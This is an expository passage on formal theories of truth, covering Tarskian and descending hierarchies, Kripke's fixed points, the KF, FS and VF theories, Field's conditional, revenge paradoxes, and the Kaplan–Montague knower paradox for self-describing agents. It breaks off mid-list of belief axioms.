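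In *Hierarchies of Tarskian Truth Predicates*, Weaver (2022) builds this condition into a formal system. He starts from any first-order theory that extends PA and adds a truth predicate T_a for every index a in a computable ordering. He also adds a predicate Acc, where Acc(a) means that one accepts the hierarchy up to a. The axioms for T_a are conditional on Acc(a), so one must prove Acc(a) before using T_a. The only axiom about Acc itself is that it is *progressive*, meaning that it holds of an index if and only if it holds of all smaller ones.

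Truth predicates help prove the inductions that justify adding more truth predicates. For any progressive property A, let J(A) be the property that b has when, for every a, A(a) implies A(a + ω^b).

1. J(A) is progressive too. If b has it, then A carries over from a to a + ω^b, from there to a + ω^b + ω^b, and so on, and therefore to the limit a + ω^(b+1). So b + 1 has it as well.
2. Since J(A) holds of 1, A holds of ω.
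3. Since J(J(A)) holds of 1, J(A) holds of ω, and so A holds of ω^ω.
4. One more J takes A to ω^(ω^ω), and each further J makes the tower one storey higher.

PA can carry out any fixed number of these steps, but the formulas grow with each step. With a truth predicate for PA, a single induction shows that all the resulting sentences are true, so A holds of the limit of all the towers, the ordinal ε₀. PA by itself cannot prove transfinite induction up to ε₀.

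To go further, Weaver uses a sequence of functions on ordinals. φ₀(b) is ω^b, φ₁ lists the ordinals that φ₀ leaves unchanged (starting with ε₀), φ₂ lists those that φ₁ leaves unchanged, and so on. Let γ₂ be ε₀, and let each γₙ₊₁ be the value at 0 of the function φ with subscript γₙ. The limit of this sequence is the ordinal Γ₀. Weaver shows that if the hierarchy over a theory has transfinite induction up to γₙ, it proves transfinite induction up to γₙ₊₁ for the theory underneath. The whole hierarchy is itself a theory, so another can be built on top of it. Finite numbers of repetitions reach all the ordinals below Γ₀, and one more after all of these passes Γ₀.

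That matters because Solomon Feferman and Kurt Schütte, in a celebrated analysis, identified Γ₀ as the exact limit of predicative reasoning, which avoids defining a set in terms of a totality that includes it. They too imagined someone climbing a hierarchy using only orderings already proved to be well-orderings. Weaver calls their analysis "utter nonsense". His main complaint is that at each stage this person proves only transfinite *induction* for sets, but needs *recursion* to build the next part of the hierarchy, and isn't entitled to infer recursion from induction.

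Whether someone climbing Weaver's hierarchy is entitled to each step depends on what it means to accept a theory. Weaver justifies the truth predicate by infinite reasoning, listing all the formulas of the old language and defining T by the infinitely long conjunction of their T-sentences. He also assumes that the person has accepted the old theory's axioms all together, as a single infinite statement. Someone who accepts each axiom of PA one at a time, and regards infinitely long sentences as meaningless, cannot use this argument to justify even the first level. The argument applies to every theory accepted by those who grant it, and it is hard to see why they should stop at Γ₀.

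### What no level can express

However high the hierarchy goes, no predicate in it covers all the levels. Suppose a mathematician claims that everything she accepts is true. Her "true" needs a subscript, say n, so her claim contains Tₙ and lies outside the range of Tₙ. If she accepts her own claim, she accepts something that is not trueₙ, and the claim is false. A larger n gives the same result.

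Some hierarchies use a two-place predicate T(n, x), "x is true at level n", so that one can quantify over levels. Someone using such a hierarchy could then say that everything they accept is true at some level. But the diagonal lemma provides a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true at any level". Because it is about all levels, it belongs to none of them, so it is not true at any level. The sentence therefore holds, and anyone who follows this reasoning accepts a sentence that is true at no level.

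The hierarchy also can't give a general account of what its predicates have in common. Tₙ is a truth predicate for Lₙ because all its T-sentences are true. Those T-sentences contain Tₙ, so "true" here has to mean trueₙ₊₁. The T-sentences thus explain truth for one language only to someone who already understands truth for a larger one. Weaver calls this the Tarskian catastrophe in his 2017 essay on the liar paradox.

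### Nixon and Dean

Kripke's best-known objection concerns speakers who, unlike a mathematician, don't know which symbols a sentence contains. During the Watergate scandal, John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, testified against him. Suppose someone says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. A defender of levels can reply that context and the speaker's intentions give "false" an unspoken subscript. But Nixon may have called Dean a liar, and Dean may have been talking about what others said, so the speaker doesn't know how high the levels go. If the subscript is too low, the statement leaves out some of Nixon's assertions.

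Sometimes no subscript is high enough. In Kripke's example:

- Dean says: "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false."
- Nixon says: "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false."

Each man means to include the other's statement, so each man's "false" must have a higher subscript than the other's, which is impossible. Yet people would have no trouble judging the two statements. If Dean has said at least one other true thing about Watergate, Nixon's statement is false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, Dean's statement is true.

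Kripke concluded that a statement should be free to "seek its own level", which depends on the facts about what people have said. He acknowledged that without fixed levels, which rule out paradox in advance, an ordinary remark can turn out to be paradoxical if the facts are unfavorable, and examining its grammar will not reveal this.

### Glanzberg's defence

Glanzberg (2012), in *Complexity and Hierarchy in Truth Predicates*, considers the example of Nixon and Dean decisive against Tarski's hierarchy, but not against hierarchies in general. His own version has much coarser levels. Each has a truth predicate like Kripke's, which applies to many sentences that contain it and leaves the liar without a truth value. Nixon and Dean can both speak at the same level. A new level is needed only when someone reasons that the liar has no truth value, so it is not true, so what it states is the case.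 Glanzberg explains that the liar is true relative to the earlier level, which has now become a topic of discussion. He thinks that if Nixon and Dean reasoned together about a liar sentence in this way, it would be right to describe them as changing levels.

A different objection is that we have one concept of truth, while a hierarchy has many. Glanzberg (2003), in *Truth, Reflection, and Hierarchies*, answered it by comparing truth with mathematical proof. Adding PA's reflection principle to PA gives a stronger theory that cannot prove its own reflection principle, and this step can be repeated without end. Each of these theories has its own provability predicate, but nobody concludes that there are many concepts of proof. In a later paper, Glanzberg was less confident of the comparison. The provability predicates are all definable in arithmetic, whereas each of Tarski's truth predicates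 requires a new language. Also, we move from PA to its reflection principle because we trust PA, but we move from one level of truth to the next because we notice that the earlier account was inadequate.

Glanzberg admits that his hierarchy never yields a complete theory of truth, but argues that its rivals don't either. His defence also depends on viewing truth as a complex property that people can understand better and better by reflecting on their language. He accepts that deflationists can't use this defence, since they hold that truth has no such hidden nature. As an account of ordinary speech, the defence concedes much to Kripke, because each level relies mostly on a predicate that applies to sentences containing it. Tarski's strict levels remain suitable for mathematics, where one can tell a sentence's level by reading it.

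### A hierarchy without a bottom

In the hierarchies so far, every sentence is a finite number of steps away from one without truth predicates, even at the infinite levels, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. The order can also be reversed, so that T₀ applies to sentences that contain T₁, T₂ and so on, and T₁ applies to those that contain T₂, T₃ and so on. The axioms are those of PA and the T-sentence Tₙ(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every n and every sentence φ whose truth predicates all have subscripts above n. Tₙ still never applies to a sentence containing Tₙ, so the liar paradox does not arise.

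In work that circulated in 1985 and appeared in 1989, Albert Visser proved that this theory has no standard model. In other words, no choice of sets of ordinary numbers for T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on makes all its axioms true. The proof uses an infinite list of sentences Y₀, Y₁, Y₂, …, where

Yₙ states that for every k > n, Yₖ is not trueₖ.

A sentence can't quantify over subscripts, but it can quantify over codes of sentences to get the same effect. Tₙ₊₁ applies to the sentences Tₖ(⌜Yₖ⌝) for all k > n + 1, so Yₙ can state that neither Yₙ₊₁ nor any of these sentences is trueₙ₊₁. Now suppose that the theory has a standard model.

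1. Suppose that some Yₙ is true in it. Then all the later sentences are false, by their T-sentences.
2. In particular, Yₙ₊₁ is false. But all the sentences after Yₙ₊₁ are false as well, which is exactly what Yₙ₊₁ states, so it is true. This is a contradiction, so every Yₙ is false.
3. Then all the sentences after Y₀ are false, so Y₀ is true, which is again a contradiction.

The theory is nevertheless consistent, because a formal proof uses only finitely many T-sentences. Suppose these are all for predicates from T₀ to Tₘ. We can let the remaining predicates apply to nothing and choose the sets for Tₘ, Tₘ₋₁, …, T₀ in that order, each as the set of truths that its T-sentences require. This makes Yₘ true and the sentences before it false. If we include more predicates, the true sentence comes later in the list, and if we include them all, no sentence in the list can take that role. The same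 argument shows that every arithmetical theorem of the theory is true, even though the theory has no standard model.

### Yablo's paradox

Visser points out in *Enayat Theories* (2019) that without the subscripts, his argument becomes Yablo's paradox, which the philosopher Stephen Yablo found independently. The paradox uses a single truth predicate and an infinite sequence of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. According to *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016), Yablo designed it to show that a paradox does not need self-reference, since no sentence in the sequence refers to itself or to an earlier one. Philosophers still disagree about whether it contains hidden circularity. One reason to suspect that it does is that obtaining the whole sequence in arithmetic requires a diagonal construction, because the formula for Yₙ, the nth sentence,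 has to mention the codes of other sentences built from that same formula.

*Theoremizing Yablo's Paradox* (2014) describes a version by Jeffrey Ketland that does not use truth at all. It applies to any relation R where everything bears R to something and, if x bears R to y and y bears R to z, then x bears R to z. Pure logic proves that no property can belong to exactly those objects that bear R only to things without the property. If R is "comes before" on the natural numbers, which form an endless sequence, this is Yablo's paradox. If there is just one object and it bears R to itself, forming a loop, it is the liar.

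Kripke remarked in 1975 that one can construct a descending chain of languages, each with a truth predicate for the next, but he didn't know whether such a chain could give rise to sentences whose truth value never gets settled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* stresses that his question was about many languages, whereas Yablo's sentences belong to one. Such chains do exist over the ordinary natural numbers. They are consistent with Visser's theorem, despite appearances, because Kripke's chain runs through a larger ordering of levels that has a bottom, and the languages on the chain can't pick out its members, so they can't express Yablo's sentences about it.

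### A proof from Gödel's second theorem

In 2018 Enayat and Pakhomov found a different proof that there can be no endless descent. Their theory has variables α, β, … for levels, so a sentence can speak of all levels at once. Its T-sentences state that φ is true at level α if and only if φ holds when its quantifiers over levels range only over the levels below α. Two further axioms state that there is at least one level and that every level has another below it. This theory is outright inconsistent. The proof treats "x is true at every level", or θ(x), as if it were a provability predicate, and shows that it obeys the three derivability conditions:

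1. *If the theory proves φ, it proves θ(⌜φ⌝).* Every axiom remains provable when one considers only the levels below some α, because there is no lowest level among those either. Induction on the length of proofs extends this to every theorem.
2. *If φ → ψ and φ are true at every level, so is ψ.* This follows from the T-sentences for the three sentences.
3. *If φ is true at every level, then "φ is true at every level" is true at every level.* At level α, the sentence in quotation marks means only that φ is true at every level below α.

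Gödel's second theorem, in Martin Löb's general form, applies to any predicate θ that obeys these conditions, so a theory that proves ¬θ(⌜0 = S0⌝) is inconsistent. The theory here does prove ¬θ(⌜0 = S0⌝), because the T-sentence for 0 = S0 shows that 0 = S0 is not true at any level, and there is at least one level. The theory is therefore inconsistent. Chains of agents that each rely on a weaker theory than the one before face a related limit.

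Enayat and Pakhomov needed this result for their theorem that adding disjunctive correctness to CT⁻ gives CT₀. Suppose that, according to the truth predicate of CT⁻, induction fails for some arithmetical formula ψ. Then 0 satisfies ψ, and x + 1 satisfies it whenever x does, but some number does not. There is no least number that fails to satisfy ψ, so the numbers that fail to satisfy it descend without end. Disjunctive correctness lets these numbers serve as the levels of a descending hierarchy of truth predicates. No such hierarchy can exist, so every induction axiom of PA is true.

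## Can one truth predicate apply to sentences that contain it?

English speakers apply the single word "true" even to sentences that contain it. Logicians call a truth predicate type-free if it works this way. Let T now apply to all sentences of arithmetic with T added, including the liar sentence λ, which is equivalent to ¬T(⌜λ⌝). By Tarski's theorem, no consistent theory that contains PA proves all the T-sentences for this language. Many of these T-sentences look harmless, such as the one for T(⌜0 = 0⌝), so an obvious idea is to drop only those that lead to inconsistency.

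### Dropping only the harmful T-sentences

In 1990 Paul Horwich proposed that a theory of truth should exclude as few T-sentences as it can while avoiding contradiction. Vann McGee's *Maximal consistent sets of instances of Tarski's schema (T)* (1992) showed why this proposal fails. McGee's main step, which *Syntax, Truth, Paradox* (Halbach and Rossi 2024) compresses into a single line, starts from any sentence φ.

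1. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula T(x) ↔ φ, gives a sentence γ such that PA proves γ ↔ (T(⌜γ⌝) ↔ φ).
2. A chain of biconditionals is true exactly when an even number of its parts are false, so the order and grouping don't matter. PA therefore proves φ ↔ (T(⌜γ⌝) ↔ γ).

The right-hand side is the T-sentence for γ, so every sentence is equivalent to some T-sentence.

Let φ be ¬Con(PA). This sentence is false, but PA can't refute it, so the T-sentence equivalent to it is consistent with PA. Adding that T-sentence to PA lets us prove that PA is inconsistent. Another T-sentence is equivalent to Con(PA). Each of the two is consistent with PA on its own, but they contradict each other, so we have to choose between them. The aim of avoiding contradiction gives no reason to prefer the one with the true consequence.

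In *Maximally Consistent Sets of Instances of Naïve Comprehension*, Incurvati and Murzi (2014) set out what follows for Horwich. Call a set of T-sentences maximal if it is consistent with PA but adding any other T-sentence would make it inconsistent with PA. Together with PA, a maximal set decides every sentence ψ, because at least one of ψ and ¬ψ is consistent with the set, and the T-sentence equivalent to it must then already be a member. By Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem, no algorithm can list axioms for such a theory. There are also uncountably many maximal sets, because someone who builds one step by step never runs out of undecided sentences and can settle each of them either way. McGee concluded that Horwich's requirement is "both too weak and too strong", because a theory that met it might still have none of the useful features of truth, and nobody could construct such a theory.

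A rule based on the form of sentences does better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we get no false arithmetical theorems if we keep the T-sentence for φ only when every T in φ stands under an even number of negation signs (reading A → B as ¬A ∨ B). This rule excludes the T-sentence for λ, whose T stands under one negation sign. But the T-sentences it keeps, like the typed ones, are too weak to prove general laws about truth.

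### Two laws that conflict

The compositional axioms of CT suggest which general laws to aim for. For every sentence A, with or without T, we would like to have

- the negation law, T(¬A) ↔ ¬T(A)
- the iteration law, T(T(A)) ↔ T(A).

The negation law and the iteration law can't both hold in a consistent theory. If the language has a symbol for the function d from the proof of the diagonal lemma, we can choose a liar sentence λ that is literally ¬T(l), where l is a term whose value is the code of λ. The negation law gives T(¬T(l)) ↔ ¬T(T(l)). The left side is T(λ), and by the iteration law the right side is equivalent to ¬T(λ), so we get the contradiction T(λ) ↔ ¬T(λ).

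Kripke's theory keeps the iteration law, while a theory by Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard keeps the negation law.

### Kripke's fixed points

After objecting to levels of truth, Kripke proposed an alternative. He imagines explaining "true" to someone who doesn't know the word. She may call a sentence true whenever she may assert it, and deny that it is true whenever she may deny the sentence. She can apply this rule immediately to "snow is white", then to "'snow is white' is true", and so on to further sentences that contain "true".

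To make this precise, Kripke let T be true of some sentences, false of others and undefined for the rest. He evaluated compound sentences by the strong three-valued rules of the logician Stephen Kleene:

- ¬φ is true if φ is false, false if φ is true, and otherwise has no value.
- φ ∨ ψ is true if at least one part is true, whatever the other part is. It is false if both parts are false, and otherwise has no value.
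- ∃xφ(x) works like a long disjunction of its instances, and ∧ and ∀ are defined from ¬, ∨ and ∃ in the usual way.

At stage 0, T is undefined for everything. At each later stage, T is true of the sentences that were true at the previous stage and false of those that were false. The table shows examples, with a dash for "no value". The truth-teller τ is a sentence equivalent to T(⌜τ⌝), or roughly "this sentence is true".

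| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | true | true | true | true |
| T(⌜0 = 0⌝) | – | true | true | true |
| ¬T(⌜T(⌜0 = S0⌝)⌝) | – | – | true | true |
| λ ∨ 0 = 0 | true | true | true | true |
| λ (liar) | – | – | – | – |
| τ (truth-teller) | – | – | – | – |
| λ ∨ ¬λ | – | – | – | – |

Once a sentence has a truth value, it keeps that value at every later stage. Kleene's rules give a compound a value only when the values already assigned determine it, so assigning more values can't change it. At the limit stage ω, T applies to every sentence it applied to at any finite stage. The sentence "all of 0 = 0, T(⌜0 = 0⌝), T(⌜T(⌜0 = 0⌝)⌝) and so on are true" therefore becomes true at ω, without a new predicate for the infinite level.

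Since there are only countably many sentences, the process eventually stops adding values. In arithmetic, it stops at the first ordinal that is not the length of any computable well-ordering. At this stage, which Kripke called a fixed point, T is true of exactly the true sentences and false of exactly the false ones (and of numbers that code no sentence), so the language contains its own truth predicate. This doesn't contradict Tarski's theorem, which applies to classical languages, where every predicate is either true or false of each object.

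The liar λ and the truth-teller τ both lack a value in the smallest fixed point, the one we reach by starting with T undefined for every sentence. By the usual liar argument, λ can't be true or false in any fixed point, and Kripke called such sentences paradoxical. But if we start with T true of τ, then τ stays true and we reach a different fixed point. We could also start with τ false. Kripke called a sentence grounded if it has a value in the smallest fixed point, so the truth-teller is ungrounded but not paradoxical. The same holds for "either this sentence or its negation is true", which is true in some fixed points and false in none.

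Kripke illustrated how ordinary remarks can be paradoxical with a story about the philosophers Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore. Russell once asked Moore whether he always told the truth, and thought that Moore's answer, "no", was the only falsehood Moore had ever told. But if everything else Moore said was true, his answer was paradoxical, whereas if he had told even one other falsehood, it was grounded and true.

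### The Kripke–Feferman theory

Kripke described his fixed points in set theory. Solomon Feferman turned the idea into axioms over PA, which he presented in lectures in 1979 and 1983. The theory, KF, uses classical logic and has induction for formulas with T. It keeps the iteration law and the laws for ∧, ∨, ∀ and ∃. In place of the negation law, it has a separate law for each kind of negated sentence, including

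- T(¬¬A) ↔ T(A)
- T(¬(A ∧ B)) ↔ T(¬A) ∨ T(¬B)
- T(¬T(A)) ↔ T(¬A).

KF has a standard model, which can be built from any of Kripke's fixed points by making T false of every sentence for which it was undefined. Kripke called this step "closing off" the predicate.

Closing off has an odd effect, which appears in KF as a theorem. Many versions of KF include an axiom that no sentence is true together with its negation. They allow this proof:

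1. Suppose T(λ). Since λ is ¬T(l), this means T(¬T(l)).
2. By the law for ¬T, it follows that T(¬λ).
3. Then λ and its negation are both true, which the axiom rules out. So ¬T(λ).
4. But ¬T(λ) is equivalent to λ, so KF proves λ.

KF therefore proves λ and also proves that λ is not true. It likewise proves λ ∨ ¬λ, as classical logic requires, and that this disjunction is not true. Someone who accepts KF has to assert some sentences while denying that they are true. Without the extra axiom, KF proves only that λ and ¬λ are either both true or both untrue.

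Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten removed the mismatch in 2006 with a theory called PKF, which uses Kleene's logic both in its proofs and for sentences under T. Everything that PKF proves holds in Kripke's fixed points. PKF gives up classical logic only for sentences that contain T, but it is much weaker than KF, even in what it proves about numbers.

Feferman showed that KF is strong enough to define, with its single truth predicate, every truth predicate in Tarski's hierarchy below level ε₀. He wanted to make explicit what someone who accepts PA is committed to, and KF lets that person do so without endlessly adding new predicates. The T-sentences for sentences in which every T is under an even number of negation signs prove the same arithmetical theorems as KF, but not its general laws.

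### The Friedman–Sheard theory

Friedman and Sheard published their theory, FS, in 1987. It extends the compositional axioms of CT, including the negation law, to sentences that contain T. In place of the iteration law, it has two rules: from a theorem φ, infer T(⌜φ⌝), and from a theorem T(⌜φ⌝), infer φ. Neither rule applies to an assumption, so one can't suppose λ and infer T(⌜λ⌝), and the usual derivation of a contradiction fails.

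A process called revision shows that FS is consistent. It starts with any set of sentences X₀ and interprets T as "belongs to X₀". X₁ is the set of sentences that are then true in the ordinary natural numbers, X₂ is the set that are true when T means "belongs to X₁", and so on. The liar sentence belongs to every other set. But from X₁ on, all the compositional laws hold, because each set contains exactly the truths of some classical interpretation. If φ holds at every step from some point on, then T(⌜φ⌝) holds at every step from one step later. A similar argument covers the reverse rule, which infers φ from T(⌜φ⌝). So every theorem of FS holds after enough revisions, with the number needed depending on its proof. The numbers stay the same throughout, so every arithmetical theorem of FS is true.

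No single step has to satisfy all the theorems, and McGee proved in *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985) that no interpretation over the ordinary numbers can. His proof uses a sentence to the effect that putting "it is true that" in front of it some finite number of times eventually yields something untrue. Let f(n, ⌜γ⌝) be the code of γ with n truth predicates in front. It codes γ for n = 0, T(⌜γ⌝) for n = 1, and so on. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence γ with

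γ ↔ ∃n ¬T(f(n, ⌜γ⌝)).

Now reason in FS:

1. Suppose ¬γ. Then T(f(n, ⌜γ⌝)) for every n. For n = 0 this gives T(⌜γ⌝).
2. It also gives T(f(n + 1, ⌜γ⌝)) for every n. The sentence with code f(n + 1, ⌜γ⌝) states that the one with code f(n, ⌜γ⌝) is true. So every instance of "T(f(n, ⌜γ⌝)) for every n" is true, and by the law for ∀ the generalization is true too.
3. FS proves that this generalization implies ¬γ. By the first rule it also proves that the implication is true, and it follows that T(⌜¬γ⌝).
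4. By the negation law, ¬T(⌜γ⌝), which contradicts line 1. So FS proves γ.
5. Applying the first rule to γ again and again, FS proves T(⌜γ⌝), T(⌜T(⌜γ⌝)⌝) and so on. For each particular n, it proves T(f(n̄, ⌜γ⌝)).
6. But from γ, FS also proves that T(f(n, ⌜γ⌝)) fails for some n.

FS is therefore ω-inconsistent and has no standard model. In each of its models, the n for which T fails is greater than every standard natural number.

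The proof uses only part of FS. A theory is also ω-inconsistent if it contains Q, proves T(⌜φ⌝) whenever it proves φ, and proves that truth is consistent, is closed under modus ponens, and holds of a generalization whenever it holds of all its instances. Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, derives this result from Löb's theorem. The derivation uses the property of remaining true however many truth predicates are put in front. If we may infer "for every n" from the infinitely many instances, this property obeys the three derivability conditions, as provability does. Since the theory proves that truth is consistent, it also proves that 0 = 1 lacks the property, which leads to a contradiction by Löb's theorem.

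Halbach and Rossi conclude that a consistency proof doesn't show that a theory of truth has escaped paradox. FS is acceptable for someone who wants only true theorems about numbers, but it is a poor theory for someone who wants T to be about sentences, since in its models T also has to cover "sentences" of infinite length.

### Supervaluations

Neither λ ∨ ¬λ nor λ → λ has a value in Kripke's smallest fixed point. Kripke pointed out that his construction also works with other rules, provided that assigning more values never changes the old ones. One option is supervaluation, a method of Bas van Fraassen's, which counts a sentence as true at a stage if it is classically true under every admissible way of extending T. λ ∨ ¬λ is classically true however we extend T, so it is true from the start. The same goes for every theorem of logic, and the sentence "every theorem of logic is true" is itself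 true in the fixed point. But λ and ¬λ still lack values, so a disjunction can be true when neither part is.

The results depend on which extensions are admissible. *Axiomatic theories of supervaluational truth* (Dopico and Hayashi 2024) compares several choices. If every extension is admissible, one makes T apply to 0 = 1, and then "0 = 1 is not true" never becomes true. The usual choice is to admit only consistent extensions, which never contain both a sentence and its negation. Andrea Cantini axiomatized this version in 1990 as the theory VF. In VF all the axioms of PA are true, including induction for T, and truth is closed under modus ponens. VF also has the axiom T(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every sentence φ. For λ this gives T(⌜λ⌝) → ¬T(⌜λ⌝), so VF, like KF, proves that λ is not true and therefore proves λ.

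VF proves the same arithmetical sentences as ID₁. For each suitable rule that generates new members of a set from old ones, ID₁ adds to PA a symbol for the smallest set closed under that rule. This definition refers to all closed sets, including the one being defined, so it is not predicative, and ID₁ goes well beyond Γ₀.

According to *Supervaluations, truth, and intuitionistic logic* (2025), Halbach suggested in 2000 that compositional theories of truth match predicative theories in strength. VF seems to fit, since it is stronger than the predicative theories and lacks the law for disjunction. But another result of Dopico and Hayashi shows that dropping that law does not by itself make a theory stronger. If we admit only consistent extensions that, for each sentence, contain either it or its negation, then "every sentence or its negation is true" becomes true, although λ is a counterexample.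 The axiom T(⌜φ⌝) → φ fails for the quoted sentence and must be dropped. The resulting theory, VFM, also lacks the law for disjunction, yet it is only as strong as KF.

### A new conditional

Under Kleene's rules, φ → ψ amounts to ¬φ ∨ ψ. The sentence ∀x(T(x) → T(x)), "everything true is true", then has no value, because its instance for λ has none. The T-sentence for λ also has no value, even though its two sides always agree. Hartry Field argues in *Indicative Conditionals, Restricted Quantification, and Naive Truth* that Kripke's construction by itself works only for languages with very limited expressive power. In *A revenge-immune solution to the semantic paradoxes* (2003) he added a new conditional under which φ → φ and all the T-sentences are theorems.

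Field uses the values 1, ½ and 0, with ½ in place of "no value". He gives every new conditional a provisional value, builds a Kripke fixed point from those values, uses the result to revise the conditionals, and repeats this through the infinite ordinals. At each stage, φ → ψ gets 1 if, from some earlier stage on, the value of φ has never exceeded that of ψ, 0 if, from some earlier stage on, it has always exceeded it, and ½ otherwise. The sentence λ → λ gets 1. Curry's sentence κ, which is equivalent to T(⌜κ⌝) → 0 = S0, alternates between 0 and 1 at successive stages, so it gets ½ at stage ω.

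The T-sentences and modus ponens hold in Field's theory, so the derivation of Curry's paradox has to fail at another step, the inference from "0 = S0 follows from T(⌜κ⌝)" to the conditional T(⌜κ⌝) → 0 = S0. Much everyday mathematical reasoning uses this kind of inference. Field can keep it for sentences that are definitely either true or false, including all sentences of arithmetic, but not for every sentence that contains T.

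The table compares the four theories. Strength here means which arithmetical sentences a theory proves.

| Theory | Keeps | Gives up | Strength | Standard model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KF | iteration law; laws for ∧, ∨, ∀, ∃ | negation law; truth of some of its own theorems | Tarski's hierarchy below ε₀ | yes |
| FS | negation law; laws for ∧, ∨, ∀, ∃; rules from φ to T(⌜φ⌝) and back | iteration law; ω-consistency | finite levels of the hierarchy | no |
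| VF | truth of all classical logic; T(⌜φ⌝) → φ | law for ∨; truth of some of its own theorems | ID₁, beyond Γ₀ | yes |
| Field's theory | every T-sentence | classical logic for sentences with T | no standard axiomatization to measure | yes |

### The revenge objection

Each of these solutions gives an account of what is wrong with the liar, and critics use that account to construct a new liar paradox. They conclude that the solution deals with the familiar paradoxes but not with semantic paradox in general (Rossi 2019).

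No stage of Kripke's fixed-point construction makes λ true, so it is natural to say that λ isn't true. In Kripke's language, however, this is the sentence ¬T(⌜λ⌝), which has no value, just like λ. Suppose we add a predicate N that is true of every sentence the fixed point doesn't make true and false of every other sentence. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ν equivalent to N(⌜ν⌝). If the fixed point makes ν true, then N is false of ν, so ν is false. If it doesn't, then N is true of ν, so ν is true. The enlarged language therefore has no fixed point, and N has to stay in a metalanguage.

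Kripke conceded this, writing that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" was still present, and did not claim to have a universal language. He meant his construction to model ordinary speech before anyone reflects on how sentences get their truth values, and notions such as "grounded" and "paradoxical" arise only with that reflection. Closing off T, as in KF, lets us assert that λ is not true. But λ then holds in the closed-off language while T is false of it, so the truth predicate for that language is again a different one.

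Field tries to answer the objection within a single language. He uses his conditional to define an operator D, "determinately", and can then assert that λ is not determinately true. The critic replies with λ₁, "this sentence is not determinately true". Field can't assert ¬Dλ₁, because that would commit him to λ₁, and he must accept whatever he asserts as determinately true. But he can assert ¬DDλ₁, that λ₁ is not determinately determinately true. For a liar sentence with two Ds he needs three, and so on. Welch describes the resulting hierarchy of notions of determinateness in *On Field's "Saving Truth from Paradox"*. Unlike Tarski's levels, it leaves Field with one truth predicate, which obeys all the T-sentences.

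The critic can also try "this sentence does not have the value 1". Field replies that the values belong to a model he builds inside set theory to prove his theory consistent. The model's domain is a set, whereas the quantifiers of our actual language range over all sets, so having the value 1 in the model is not the same as being true. This distinction protects the theory from contradiction, but it also means that Field can't explain the liar's defect by citing its value of ½. He also has to deny that any notion of "not true" definitely applies or fails to apply to each sentence. Many critics believe they understand such a notion perfectly well.

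## What can an agent say about its own beliefs without contradiction?

An agent that reasons in a formal language needs words for what it knows and believes as well as for what is true. Some kinds of self-description are safe, but several natural assumptions about knowledge and belief lead to the same contradiction as the T-sentences. This happens even though nobody expects an agent to know every truth, and beliefs can be false.

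### What Tarski's theorem allows

By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938, for every computation A that takes a program's text as input, some program carries out A on its own text. The proof resembles that of the diagonal lemma. Let B be a program that takes any text x, writes out the program "run x on the input x", and applies A to the result. When B runs on its own text, it writes out "run B on the input B", which is the program that is running, and applies A to it. If A prints its input, this program prints its own source code.

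A program can refer to its own text, and a theory can express that it proves φ, using the sentence □φ. Tarski's theorem rules out neither, because a program's text is a finite string and provability, unlike truth, is definable in arithmetic.

Agents also need to describe what they don't know. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, imagines a robot that moves blocks and stores what it knows as sentences. Someone adds a striped block and asks the robot to put it on top of another one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, but first it has to realize that it doesn't know. With K for "the robot knows", it could express this as

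∀x(About(x, striped) → ¬K(x)),

where About(x, striped) means that x codes a sentence containing the name "striped". But the robot can't know this sentence. If it did, the sentence would be true, since whatever is known is true. The sentence contains the name "striped", so by its own account the robot would not know it. Nobody designed this sentence to refer to itself. It does so because it is about all sentences of a certain kind and happens to be one of them.

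### The Kaplan–Montague theorem

The general result came out of the surprise examination paradox. A teacher announces an exam for next week, on a day the students won't know in advance. The students argue that it can't be on Friday, because they would know by Thursday evening, then that it can't be on Thursday either, and so on. According to *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox* (2014), the version with no days left is the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. In that version, the only remaining question is whether someone knows a sentence about their own knowledge.

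Take a theory that contains Q and has a predicate K, and make two assumptions:

- Factivity: the theory proves K⌜φ⌝ → φ for every sentence φ.
- Necessitation: whenever the theory proves φ, it also proves K⌜φ⌝.

Then the theory is inconsistent:

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D for which the theory proves D ↔ ¬K⌜D⌝.
2. Suppose K⌜D⌝. By factivity D follows, and by line 1 so does ¬K⌜D⌝. So the theory proves ¬K⌜D⌝.
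3. By line 1, it proves D.
4. By necessitation, it proves K⌜D⌝, which contradicts line 2.

Factivity is one half of each T-sentence. The other half, φ → K⌜φ⌝, would make the agent know every truth. The proof uses only necessitation in its place, which gives K⌜φ⌝ for sentences that the theory has already proved. Every predicate that satisfies all the T-sentences meets both assumptions, so the syntactic form of Tarski's theorem follows from this one. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, note that of the two main families of type-free truth theories, FS rejects factivity and KF rejects necessitation.

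Necessitation in this form comes from a 1963 paper by Montague. The paradox also arises without the general rule. The proof of D uses some arithmetic, some logic and the sentence K⌜D⌝ → D. An agent that knows all of these, and knows whatever follows from what it knows, can repeat lines 1 to 3 and come to know D. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) emphasizes that this version of the paradox depends on the agent knowing that its own knowledge is factive.

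### Belief is no safer

Factivity is not a reasonable requirement for belief. In 1980 Richmond Thomason showed that there is still a problem if the agent merely *believes* that its beliefs are true. Bolander's version of the theorem uses a belief predicate B and makes these assumptions for all sentences φ and ψ:

- Self-trust: B⌜B⌜φ⌝ → φ⌝.
- Arithmetic: B⌜φ⌝, if φ is a theorem of Q (including theorems of logic that contain B).
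- Distribution: B⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜ψ⌝).
- Consistency: ¬(B⌜φ⌝ ∧ B⌜¬φ⌝).
- Positive introspection: B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜B⌜φ⌝⌝.

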